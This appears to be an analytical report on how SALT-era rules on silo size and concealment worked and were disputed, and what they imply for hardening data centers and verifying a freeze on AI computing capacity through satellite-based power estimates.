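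Brown wrote that even the theoretical ability to destroy over 90 percent of American ICBMs would not amount to a disarming first strike or make a surprise attack more likely. Submarines and bombers could still retaliate, which answers part of Van Cleave's objection. But Brown was in effect conceding that hardening alone could no longer protect the silos.

Congress had reached a similar view earlier, when it cut money for putting the planned MX missile in fixed silos from the 1977 budget. The Air Force was then studying ways to move each missile among several shelters, so that the Soviets would have to attack all of them. Lieutenant General Alton Slay, who succeeded Evans, told senators in 1976 that using silos as the shelters would be "infinitely better" than the alternatives he was proposing. But silos counted as launchers under SALT. John Walsh, a Pentagon official, said the United States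 could build more of them if it could redefine the launcher as the canister holding the missile. Under the existing definition, each side could harden its silos as much as it liked but could not dig empty ones to hide its missiles among.

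## The limit on silo dimensions

A side that hardened a silo could make it only slightly bigger. Agreed Statement C of the *Interim Agreement* provides that during modernization "the dimensions of land-based ICBM silo launchers will not be significantly increased". In a common understanding reached the same day, Smith and Semenov defined a significant increase as one of more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions".

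The limit is stated as a range, so it is unclear whether a side could enlarge a silo by 13 percent. American officials generally treated the limit as 15 percent.

This was also the only rule that could hinder hardening. A wider shaft can hold a wider missile, or the same missile with more rattle space around it. Under a 15 percent limit, a shaft 4 meters across could grow to 4.6 meters, which adds 30 centimeters on every side for either purpose.

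### Why the negotiators limited the hole

The United States had wanted to limit the missiles themselves. Article II's ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones and the ban on new silos together froze the number of heavy launchers. Kissinger put that number at 308, while the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study of Soviet compliance, gives 313, the same figure as Jackson. But the agreement does not define "heavy", so a side could design a much larger missile, call it light and put it in a light missile's silo.

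The American delegation tried and failed to get a limit on missile volume. Graybeal told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979 that the delegation then sought a limit on silo dimensions. The Americans wanted to keep the Soviets from installing the SS-9 in silos built for the much smaller SS-11. An SS-9 was too big for an SS-11 silo, so limiting the silo's dimensions would keep it out without requiring the two sides to agree on what counted as a heavy missile.

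The wording came out of messy bargaining at the Moscow summit. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a speaker who was probably Brezhnev calls the word "insignificant" very vague and suggests using a percentage, so that legislators in either country would have no doubts. He also says the two sides could modify their missiles without changing the dimensions of the missiles or their silos. If the two governments had written that into the agreement, it would have ruled out the SS-19.

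Kissinger later told Ford that Brezhnev had at one point agreed to no increase in silo dimensions, but that Leonid Smirnov, a Soviet deputy premier, withdrew the agreement the next day. Gromyko then offered the word "substantially" as a concession. According to the State Department's record, Kissinger replied that the Soviets had said "significantly" the day before and that Washington had already approved that word. He asked whether they would accept 10 to 15 percent. "In general, we are," Gromyko said. Kissinger complained that he had wasted three hours with Brezhnev and two with Gromyko.

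### What 15 percent allows

None of this settled what the percentage applied to. In the National Security Council minutes of March 1975, Kissinger admits that the two sides never fully defined whether the limit covered growth in all directions or just in one. The difference is large. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its diameter, d, and its depth, h:

V = (π/4) × d² × h

Because the diameter is squared, widening a silo adds more than twice as much volume as deepening it by the same percentage.

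| What grows | Added volume at 10 percent | Added volume at 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 10% | 15% |
| Diameter only | 21% | 32% |
| Depth and diameter | 33% | 52% |

Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the negotiating background permitted a 15 percent increase in a silo's depth or diameter, or possibly some combination of the two, but not 15 percent in both. The Heritage Foundation, which quotes him, estimates that a silo's volume would grow by nearly 30 percent if one dimension increased by 15 percent and by almost 52 percent if both did. The first estimate is imprecise, because the volume would grow by 15 percent if only the depth increased and by 32 percent if only the diameter did.

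Laird had meanwhile told Jackson in writing that the Soviets could increase the volume of their light missiles by only about 30 percent. Nitze's reading allows a similar increase for a silo, but Laird applied the limit to missiles, which the rule did not cover.

SALT II capped the growth of a silo's internal volume at 32 percent. The treaty does not explain the number, but a silo that becomes 15 percent wider and no deeper grows in volume by a factor of 1.15², or 1.3225. The negotiators very probably got the figure by applying SALT I's 15 percent limit to the diameter alone, which would explain why they didn't choose a rounder number.

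SALT II let each side divide the increase between diameter and depth as it wished, within the 32 percent total. This ruled out the 52 percent reading. A side could also use the whole allowance on one dimension, either widening the silo by just under 15 percent or deepening it by 32 percent. The new rule therefore allowed a greater increase in depth than the old one.

The negotiators closed two other gaps. They set the baseline as the silo's dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later, so that a side could not enlarge a silo by 32 percent and then measure a further increase from the new size. They also applied the limit to internal dimensions, so a side could thicken the walls outward without using any of the allowance.

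### The SS-19

The Soviets began testing the SS-19 in April 1973 and later installed it in rebuilt SS-11 silos. The missile was not a complete surprise. Senator Charles Percy said the Soviets had told the Americans during SALT I that they would build a missile about halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal described this as a conversation between two advisers, not an official Soviet statement, but said the Americans knew that new and probably larger missiles were coming.

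The United States responded on the day of signing with a unilateral statement that it would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. According to a State Department note, a delegation telegram of 23 May already contained the text, so the Americans were preparing for a refusal three days before the signing. Graybeal thought the Soviets refused because they knew how big the SS-19 would be.

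Graybeal remembered the American dividing line between light and heavy missiles as 70 cubic meters, roughly the volume of the SS-11. The statement gives no figure, and Kissinger told Ford that Washington never explained what it meant by "significantly". The SS-19 was well over any line the Americans had in mind, since even Laird's 30 percent would have limited a light missile to about 90 cubic meters.

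| | SS-11 | SS-19 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 69 cubic meters | about 100 cubic meters | about 45% |
| Throw-weight | 1,800 pounds | 7,000 pounds | about 290% |

Throw-weight is the payload a missile can carry, including its warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. The volumes in the table come from the Heritage Foundation, and the throw-weights are those Schlesinger gave Ford in 1975.

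The bigger missile fit mainly because the Soviets used the space in the silo better. Colby told Ford that the silo was the same size. Duckett added that the Soviets had deepened some silos by 15 percent, but that these had a smaller diameter and so less volume. Kissinger recalled that Brezhnev had indignantly denied in several meetings that the Soviets were enlarging the silos, and had ruled out every method except digging deeper, which they then used.

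The reconstruction was still extensive. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, officials showed Ford a photograph of the massive new segments that crews installed after removing major parts of an old SS-11 silo. The work took about a year. Colby explained that the Soviets had to use the same hole but could modify it. Schlesinger said the rebuilt silos might be more than 15 percent bigger in volume, which is hard to reconcile with Duckett's account. Even if he was right, that alone would not have broken the rule, because a silo that is 15 percent wider has 32 percent more volume. The Heritage Foundation, which had reason to look for a violation, accepted that American intelligence had not detected any silos enlarged beyond the limit.

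The United States did not complain until early 1975, almost two years after the first tests. McCrory told the senators that analysts had needed time to measure the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal said officials had also argued about how to approach the problem.

The complaint was weak because it rested on a unilateral American statement that the Soviets had rejected. Schlesinger saw the irony that if both countries built missiles of this size, only the United States would be violating the statement, since only it had accepted it. This was a practical concern because the Pentagon was planning the MX. Kissinger said the MX would be in the same class as the SS-19 even without a larger silo, and that American silos had more unused space than Soviet ones.

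The commission stopped discussing the SS-19 because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a dividing line between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal thought that if the United States negotiated the same issue in two places, it would probably "buy the same horse twice".

### The SALT II settlement

At the March 1975 meeting, Fred Iklé, the director of ACDA, said the United States was trying to define missile size by throw-weight. Kissinger said, "That they will never accept," but the Soviets later did. SALT II classed an ICBM as heavy if it had a greater launch-weight (the weight of the fully loaded missile) or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when they signed the treaty. The treaty named the SS-19 as the heaviest light missile on both measures.

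The Soviets therefore kept the SS-19 as a light missile, and the United States got an agreed limit on anything larger. But the treaty did not specify the SS-19's weights. Glenn worried that the United States had again supplied the numbers, 90,000 kilograms of launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms of throw-weight, and that the Soviets had not replied. McCrory answered that the United States had presented these as figures it would use for its own new light ICBM, not as the SS-19's weights. Graybeal thought such a statement was useful because the Soviets could hardly complain later about something the United States had told them it would do.

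SALT II also limited the missiles more directly. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. A missile counted as new if, for example, its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from those of a type already tested. The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type than that type had carried in tests.

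These limits were harder to check than the size of a silo. Monitoring them depended partly on telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. Graybeal expected telemetry to be one of the most sensitive subjects in any SALT II dispute, because the United States would have to discuss which signals it needed without revealing how much it could already read.

### Whether the rule worked

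Almost everyone who studied the SS-19 in detail agreed that it did not violate SALT I. Kissinger told Ford that the Soviets were acting legally, and the State Department reached the same conclusion in its 1979 report. The Heritage Foundation objected that the new Soviet missiles violated the spirit of the agreement, but conceded that this was the American view of its spirit and that the Soviets had kept to the letter.

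The better criticism is that the rule was too loose. The defense analyst Colin Gray, whom the Heritage study quotes, argued that it put no "meaningful restraint" on the size of light missiles. His main evidence was cold launch, in which compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo before its engine ignites. In a hot launch, the engine fires inside the silo, so the designer has to leave space for the exhaust. Gray estimated that cold launch could increase the usable diameter by up to half. A missile of the same length could then have up to 2.25 times the volume without any change to the silo.

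Gray's example does not fit the SS-19, which used a hot launch. He was also wrong to say there was no restraint, since the rule kept out the SS-9. But he was right that the limit on silo dimensions only loosely limited missiles.

Graybeal, who had worked on the negotiations, argued that the rule had never been meant to do more. He told the senators that it did not solve the SS-19 problem and that "no one should have dreamed that it solved it". This is a fair account of the text, but some of his superiors had encouraged Congress to expect more. Kissinger had cited the 10 to 15 percent limit as a safeguard in 1972, and Laird had described it as a limit on missile volume. Senators who relied on Laird's answer had good reason to feel misled, more by their own government than by the Soviets.

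The underlying difficulty is that a container's size is only one of the things that determine what its contents can do. For a missile in a silo:

throw-weight = silo volume × share of the silo the missile fills × throw-weight per cubic meter of missile

SALT I limited only the first of the three factors. The SS-11 carried about 26 pounds of throw-weight per cubic meter of missile volume and the SS-19 about 70, so most of the gain in throw-weight came from a more efficient missile. Even under the volume limit the Americans had wanted, a missile of 70 cubic meters that was as efficient as the SS-19 would have carried about 4,900 pounds, nearly three times as much as the SS-11. This calculation is rough because throw-weight does not rise exactly in line with volume, but it suggests that the American proposal would have prevented less than half of the increase.

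William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, similarly told Ford that technology was moving toward putting more into a small volume, so volume was not a good measure of capability in the long run. A cap on the size of a data center would have the same weakness, because the owner could put better chips in the same building.

Limiting the size of a container works best against something that already exists and is too big to fit. The negotiators knew the size of the SS-9 and could choose a limit that excluded it. They could not do the same for a missile that Soviet engineers were still designing, especially since the engineers could make it fit the silo.

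## The ban on deliberate concealment

Every limit in the *Interim Agreement*, including the one on silo size, depended on each side's satellites having a reasonably clear view of the other's forces. Article V protected that view, and Article XII of the ABM Treaty did the same in almost identical words.

The first paragraph of Article V required each side to use its national technical means in keeping with international law. The second barred each side from interfering with the other side's means. The third barred "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means" of compliance with the agreement, but did not require either side to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices".

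### Interference

Interference means acting against the satellite or sensor itself, for instance by jamming it, while concealment means hiding what it is meant to observe. The second paragraph protected only tools that operated lawfully, so it covered satellites but would not have covered a spy plane crossing Soviet territory without permission.

The ban on interference doesn't contain the word "deliberate", so even accidental interference may have been a breach. The Standing Consultative Commission's mandate lists "unintended interference" as something for the two sides to consider, which suggests a gentler approach to accidents. If a Soviet transmitter disrupted an American satellite by mistake, the United States could ask for a remedy without proving intent. The mandate doesn't list unintended concealment.

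In 1975 American analysts investigated signs that the Soviets might be blinding US satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken natural gas pipelines, and that American monitoring had not suffered. The State Department described the incident in its 1979 compliance report, which the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed. The department also rejected a charge that the Soviet anti-satellite program violated the agreements, which prohibited using such a weapon against American satellites but not developing one.

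### Intent and effect

"Deliberate concealment" could include any cover that a crew put up on purpose, or only one put up to hide something. The first reading makes the word "deliberate" almost useless, since any roof over a silo is built on purpose. The second is more natural, but it requires an analyst to judge the crew's motive from a photograph.

The agreement banned deliberate concealment only if it impeded verification, but didn't define whether "impede" included making verification slower or less certain, or meant only preventing it. The ban also covered only verification of the agreement's own provisions, so a side could hide anything the agreement didn't limit. For example, it could keep stored missiles out of sight, because the limits applied to launchers.

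Concealment breached Article V only if it was deliberate and impeded verification. Read strictly, the article allowed a cover that hid an entire silo if it wasn't meant to conceal anything, as well as a cover that was meant to conceal but hid nothing important.

The exemption for current practices covered what each side was already doing. Factories and shipyards have roofs, as data centers do, and neither government was going to remove them. But the agreement does not list the exempt practices, so anyone arguing later about what was "current" in 1972 would have had to rely on old photographs and the owner's word. It is also unclear whether a side could use an existing practice much more often or on a larger scale.

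### The Minuteman shelters

From 1962 to 1972, American crews building or modernizing Minuteman silos worked under weather covers of 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet for the hardening work. Between 4 and 12 shelters were in place at any time, and each stayed up for 10 days to 4 weeks, depending on the weather.

Twelve shelters would have hidden only about 1 percent of American ICBM silos at a time, but the crews kept moving them. With eight shelters in use and 19 days at each silo, the midpoints of the two ranges, crews would have covered about 150 silos a year, or most of the 1,000 Minuteman silos over six years. This rough estimate helps explain the Soviet concern. Crews put the shelters over silos they were rebuilding, when Soviet analysts most needed to check that the silos weren't growing by more than 15 percent.

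The Soviet Union argued that the shelters could count as deliberate concealment and that the United States should stop using them. The United States replied that their only purpose was to keep out the weather. Graybeal called the shelters "the only real and legitimate Soviet concern" of the five the Soviets raised.

The Americans probably had the better case under the text, because the public record contains no sign that the crews were trying to hide anything. The exemption for current practices supported their case less. The new shelters had almost four times the area of the largest old ones, so the Soviets could fairly answer that the practice had changed.

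In early 1977 the two governments confirmed that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impede verification, and the United States decided to shrink its shelters by almost half. The confirmed standard left out the word "deliberate", which brought it close to the Soviet position, although the United States insisted that it had complied all along. At about 1,400 square feet, the smaller shelters would still be twice the size of the largest cover used before 1973. The Soviets complained that they still hindered satellite observation, and the United States answered that it had done enough.

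The agreement's five-year term ended on 3 October 1977. In late September, each government had announced that it would do nothing contrary to the agreement while the SALT II talks continued, provided the other showed the same restraint, so Article V continued as a political promise. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, contains both statements.

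In November 1978 the Soviets raised the shelters again, this time with a stronger argument. Minuteman II carried one warhead and Minuteman III carried three, and SALT II was going to cap launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Soviet negotiators said the two kinds of launcher were hard to tell apart and the shelters made it harder. The shelters were no bigger than before, but the Soviets would soon have more to verify at each silo. Whether a cover impedes verification therefore depends partly on what the treaty limits.

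The Americans repeated that the shelters were for protection from the weather but offered to give them up, and crews stopped using them in May 1979. By then the concession was fairly minor, since the Air Force was due to finish hardening the last Minuteman wing that year.

### Soviet covers

American officials were already worried about concealment before the signing. On 20 May 1972 the US delegation stressed the importance of applying Article V to "fitting out or berthing submarines". Fitting out means equipping a submarine once its hull is in the water. The agreement capped missile submarines and their launchers, so a covered dock could have hidden a violation. The exemption already protected covered building halls if they were current practice, which may be why the Americans focused on submarines that had left the halls.

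This statement was unilateral, but it had a firmer basis than the one on heavy missiles because it gave an American reading of an article both sides had accepted.

In 1974 the Soviets substantially increased the concealment around their strategic weapons programs. The State Department did not publicly describe the covers or say where they were, so it is hard to judge how serious this was. The department acknowledged that none of the concealment had prevented verification, but feared that it might impede verification if it kept growing. The United States raised the issue, and in early 1975 its analysts concluded that the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding.

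That outcome fits the exemption for current practices. Washington could not easily demand that the Soviets end concealment they had practiced before 1972, but it could object to an increase. The increase ended, but the Soviets did not necessarily uncover anything, and much of what they hid in 1974 may have stayed hidden.

In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a silo that the Soviets were converting at a missile test range. American officials said the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions and would reduce confidence between the parties. The Soviets answered that the agreement's provisions did not apply. The State Department did not report their reasoning, but presumably they meant that this was a test silo. If so, the argument was weak, because the limit on silo dimensions makes no exception for test ranges. The Soviets later removed the net anyway.

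The United States complained about the effect of a Soviet net at about the same time as it defended its own shelters on the grounds of their purpose. Buchheim told the senators that most governments see compliance in much the same way, "but from opposite sides of the mirror". The overlap between the two disputes may help explain why the United States shrank its shelters that year, though the State Department did not make that connection.

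The Soviets also reportedly encrypted some of the telemetry from tests of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. The Heritage Foundation repeated a charge that this violated Article V because American analysts could not read the data. But the analysts later decoded some of it and concluded that the missile had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. Replacing the ballast with fuel would have given it intercontinental range.

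The charge also had a legal problem, because the agreement did not limit mobile ICBMs. Encryption that hid the SS-20's range therefore did little to impede verification of the agreement's terms. The State Department also held that Soviet encoding of telemetry had not impeded verification.

### What SALT II added

The SALT II *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) kept the wording of Article V almost unchanged. The negotiators attached several statements to it, most of which addressed disputes from the previous six years:

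- Deliberate concealment meant measures "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". This made purpose part of the definition.
- The ban applied to testing, including attempts to hide which missile went with which launcher. The Soviets could no longer have defended the net by pointing out that it was at a test range.
- Either side could encrypt telemetry, but neither could deliberately deny it when the denial impeded verification.
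- Neither side could use shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification.

The shelter rule applied "in addition to" the general ban and did not mention intent, so a shelter that blocked the view would have been a violation even if it was built only to keep out the weather. The commission could also consider "unintended impeding" of verification, which let a side raise other accidental obstructions without alleging cheating.

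Another statement allowed both sides to test penetration aids, such as decoys that help warheads get past missile defenses. Decoys are meant to deceive the defender's radar during an attack, but without this exception, one side could have argued that the other's tests of them were deliberate concealment.

### Vague or precise wording

Graybeal thought the United States had been "smart" not to define deliberate concealment too closely. He believed that exact limits encourage the other side to design around them, and that general language leaves more room to challenge unforeseen activities. Because the wording was loose, the United States also did not have to list the telemetry it needed.

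He told the senators that clear definitions were essential for the parties to agree on what they were limiting and by how much. He argued for loose wording mainly in rules about conduct, such as concealment or the testing of radars, which can take many forms.

His best evidence came from the ABM Treaty, which barred the parties from testing air-defense radars "in an ABM mode". In April 1972 the United States issued a unilateral statement explaining what it would count as such a test and exempting radars used for range safety or for measurements at a test range. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the SA-5, a Soviet air-defense system, was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. Graybeal remembered them mentioning the American statement, and conceded that it "may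 have hurt us". In Buchheim's account, the Soviets described their activity in terms that fit the statement but did not refer to it. In both accounts, the Soviet excuse matched an exemption the Americans had written. The radar activity stopped shortly after the United States complained.

Critics drew the opposite lesson from SALT I. The Heritage Foundation argued that the undefined terms were deliberate, because they left room for weapons the Soviets were developing or about to test. It expected the Soviets to exploit any opening in the text, whatever Americans thought the spirit of the agreement required. Graybeal agreed about the spirit, which he called "an American invention". This is awkward for his case, since a broad clause works only if the other side is somewhat willing to accept a reasonable reading. But the Heritage Foundation also thought it virtually impossible to write an arms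 treaty with no room for conflicting interpretations, so the disagreement was partly one of degree.

Senators were more worried about who would apply the rules. Glenn predicted that an administration that had spent millions promoting SALT II would be reluctant to accuse the Soviets of violating it. Graybeal disagreed because he thought leaving a question unanswered would increasingly undermine the treaty. Muskie pointed out that the public tends to believe a specific charge over a general assurance that all is well. Vague wording makes both problems worse because it gives officials more discretion and outsiders less to judge them by.

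The record gives each side some support. Loose wording let the United States question the growth in concealment in 1974 and the net in 1977, although the treaty text mentioned neither. It also let the United States keep large shelters in use for six years, because the Soviets had no rule on size to cite. SALT II's combination of a general ban with specific rules for known problems was probably better than either alone. Graybeal's argument is strongest for telemetry, where a precise rule could give away secrets, and much weaker for shelters, which both countries could already photograph.

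### Hiding missiles among many shelters

The American plan for the MX missile posed a harder problem, because its purpose was concealment. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose a scheme in which crews would secretly move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. An attacker who couldn't find the missiles would have to hit 23 shelters for each one.

The scheme was clearly deliberate, so its legality under the concealment ban depended on whether it impeded verification. SALT II limited how many launchers each side had but did not require either side to reveal where a mobile launcher was, so the Soviets were entitled to count the missiles but not to locate them. The plan was roughly to open ports in the shelter roofs from time to time so that the inside was visible to satellites, then close them and move the missiles again.

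Article V had required each side only to refrain from obstructing the other's satellites. Under the MX plan, the missiles' owner would have to help those satellites, through what negotiators called cooperative measures. The Office of Technology Assessment called this requirement unprecedented. American planners would also have to design each procedure with a future Soviet mobile missile in mind, since the Soviets could claim the same rights. The office expected US negotiators to ask for some procedures they could do without, so that the essential ones would survive the bargaining.

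Even a reliable count would hold only for the day it was made. With 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters, 4,400 shelters would be empty, compared with the 150 or so extra launchers that had worried Colby in the III-X case. The Office of Technology Assessment was concerned that if the Soviets built a similar system, they would already have the shelters, transport and crews to deploy missiles quickly from storage if they renounced a treaty. They might also secretly add a few extra missiles, which would be hard to detect afterward.

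The Soviets had a more basic objection, that every shelter was itself a fixed ICBM launcher, in which case SALT II would have banned the new shelters outright. The United States answered that a shelter could not fire an MX without a separate launcher that brought its own power, communications and other equipment. The American reading fits how the shelters worked, but the Soviet one was easier to verify, because a country can count shelters by satellite without knowing what is in them.

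A country cannot always hide its missiles from attack and still let the other side count them, as the case of missiles on surface ships showed. Distinctive markings or restricted patrol areas would have made the ships easier to count, but also easier to follow and sink. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, SALT II banned such missiles because the negotiators found no arrangement that allowed adequate verification and still left the ships reasonably safe. The MX shelters offered a possible way around this problem, because the owner could reshuffle the missiles after each count. President Ronald Reagan abandoned the scheme in October 1981, so nobody found out whether the counting would have worked.

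### From START I to New START

The next treaties reversed SALT II's rule on shelters. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, banned concealment measures that impede verification. It dropped the word "deliberate", which made the general ban stricter. But Article IX exempted cover and concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas, and "environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had nearly the same ban and exemptions in its Article X.

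| | Did concealment have to be deliberate? | Weather shelters over silos |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement, 1972 | Yes | Not mentioned; current practices exempt |
| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Yes, except for shelters over silos | Banned if they impeded verification |
| START I, 1991 | No | Exempt |
| New START, 2010 | No | Exempt |

The exemptions were acceptable largely because verification no longer relied on satellites alone. Both START treaties required the parties to exchange data on their forces and admit inspectors to their bases, so an inspector could visit a silo that a satellite could not see into. The exemption for deployment areas also suited the Soviet Union, and later Russia, which relied on their mobile missiles being hard to find.

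Inspections had made the exemption for shelters tolerable, so this arrangement weakened when they ended and the exemption remained. The two countries suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023.

New START, including its ban on concealment, expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement. The treaty allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have brought back the inspections. The United States did not formally accept, and President Trump called for a new treaty instead.

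## Hardening a data center without adding capacity

Hardening a data center in place means strengthening a declared site so that it survives a stronger attack, without raising its compute capacity. The SALT silos are an imperfect model because a silo was already underground and held one missile, while a data center stands in the open, depends on machinery outside its walls, and holds chips that its owner will probably want to replace within a few years. Building work that protects the chips can also hide them or make room for more.

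### How to protect a data center

The simplest protection is a solid barrier between the chips and the attacker. In January 2026 the Pentagon published a three-page guide to shielding important sites from drones. It recommends concrete walls, hardened roofs, overhead nets and fishing line, according to SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More*. The outer layer is meant to set off the explosive before it reaches anything important.

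Strong walls don't protect most of a data center's cooling and power equipment, which stands outside. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat within minutes. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, cited in Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, suggests building screens around generators and ventilation units. Owners can also bury cables and keep spare transformers far enough apart that one explosion can't destroy them all.

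A nuclear weapon exploding high above the atmosphere poses a different threat, an electromagnetic pulse. This burst of radio energy drives strong currents through power lines and circuits, and it can ruin electronics in a building that is otherwise undamaged. To keep the pulse out, engineers enclose the server hall in a continuous metal skin, fit filters where power cables enter, and bring data in over optical fiber, which carries no current. Satellites can't confirm this shielding because it is inside the walls, but it doesn't add computing capacity.

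The Pentagon guide sums up its advice as "Harden, Obscure, Perimeter", and it recommends camouflage nets and decoys alongside concrete. Both hardening and concealment would matter to an agreement on computing modeled on SALT I, which allowed the first but restricted the second. Moving patrols and checkpoints farther out, as the guide also advises, would not affect such an agreement.

### The attacks of 2026

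The guards, fences and alarms at data centers are meant to keep out intruders. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from fighting the fires (Associated Press, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026). Six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several of the damaged sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

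Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centers that autumn. On 23 September drones twice struck a Kyiv exhibition center that housed a data center, and the facility announced on 1 October that it was shutting down completely, according to EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*. Ukrainian drones then hit three sites belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex on 8, 9 and 11 October. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* reports that the last site, in Vladimir, shut down entirely. Yandex later admitted that it could not recover 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

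On 14 October drones hit Russia's biggest data center, at Balakovo, which belongs to the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The bank said its services were running normally, but users reported disruptions, including to its AI service. Builders had finished only the first phase of the complex, so Sberbank may not have been relying on it much. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* reports that some commentators took the bank's account as proof that it had protected its sites better than Yandex, but the evidence for that is thin.

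Moscow was already pressing owners to protect their sites better. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that a late-August decree lets the government take temporary control of critical facilities whose operators fail to protect them, and that some operators had begun strengthening defenses around their outdoor equipment. After the October strikes, the Digital Development Ministry completed guidelines for the whole industry. For existing sites, the ministry proposes nets, electronic jamming and measures to make the buildings less visible from the air. New sites would have to protect their server halls, cooling and power supply against shock waves and shrapnel, according to Cybernews' *Russian data centers seek cover from Ukraine's drones*.

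Hardening a data center this way looks affordable. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* quotes a Russian investment director who puts shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5 to 10 percent of a site's cost, compared with a loss of 87 percent if drones destroy it. These figures come from one investor, but a typical AI data center costs about $3.8 billion per 100 megawatts, most of it for servers, so spending $190 million to $380 million to protect each 100 megawatts is plausible.

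Spare capacity elsewhere may protect a service better than hardening its data center does. A strike on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, but only about one customer in twenty noticed, because the company had reserved enough computing in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Russian companies are now looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. A freeze on AI computing would restrict this kind of backup capacity. Owners who can't build a second site have more reason to harden the first, which strengthens the case for allowing them to.

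### What a freeze could count

Data centers have no unit as obvious to count as the silo launcher. Negotiators could count sites or chips, or measure floor area, electric power, or the operations per second the chips can perform.

| Unit | What outsiders can see | What needs access or records | What an owner could still increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Cleared land, buildings, power lines | Who uses the site | Buildings on the same campus |
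| Floor area | Outlines of roofs | Which rooms hold servers | Power and chips per room |
| Power | Cooling units, generators, substations | Actual consumption, spare equipment | Computing per megawatt |
| Chips | Almost nothing | Number installed | Power of each chip |
| Operations per second | Nothing directly | Number and type of chips | Efficiency of the software |

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, provides the best public evidence on what outsiders can see. It treats buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator. Under a definition like that, a limit on the number of sites would leave plenty of room to build, because a campus could add buildings and still count as one site. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia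 had three buildings in operation by August 2026, and one report suggests it could eventually have as many as 50, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

The other units are related by a simple identity:

compute capacity = floor area × power per square meter × computing per unit of power

A freeze on floor area still lets the owner raise the other two factors. The Balakovo complex was designed for 3,500 racks (the cabinets that hold servers), each drawing 12 to 15 kilowatts, or about 42 to 53 megawatts in all. An Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so with a large enough power supply, the owner could use eight to ten times as much power on the same floor.

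Power is a better measure, and outsiders can estimate it. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside, on the roof or the ground around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and use that to estimate the power the servers use. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The diesel generators and the size of the substation provide two more estimates. For each building at Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas used by OpenAI, six sources gave estimates between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

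Epoch uses this method to put the largest site, an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts of IT power, which is the power for computing equipment and excludes cooling. About 80 percent of the time, the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of Epoch's estimate, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts could easily use 75 or 135. Epoch also mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Some standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans.

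A rule modeled on the silo limit, with 15 percent growth allowed, therefore couldn't be checked with these absolute estimates. Changes are easier to detect, because an analyst who can't tell whether a building uses 90 or 120 megawatts can still see four new cooling units beside it. But the two governments would have to agree on how to count the units, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that even Epoch's public method lacks detailed instructions for analyzing the images.

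Data centers with equal power can also differ in computing capacity, which Epoch measures in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's performance. Horinger has 18 percent of the power of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis but 7 percent of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less with the same electricity. China would have good reason to reject a common power limit, at least until its chips caught up.

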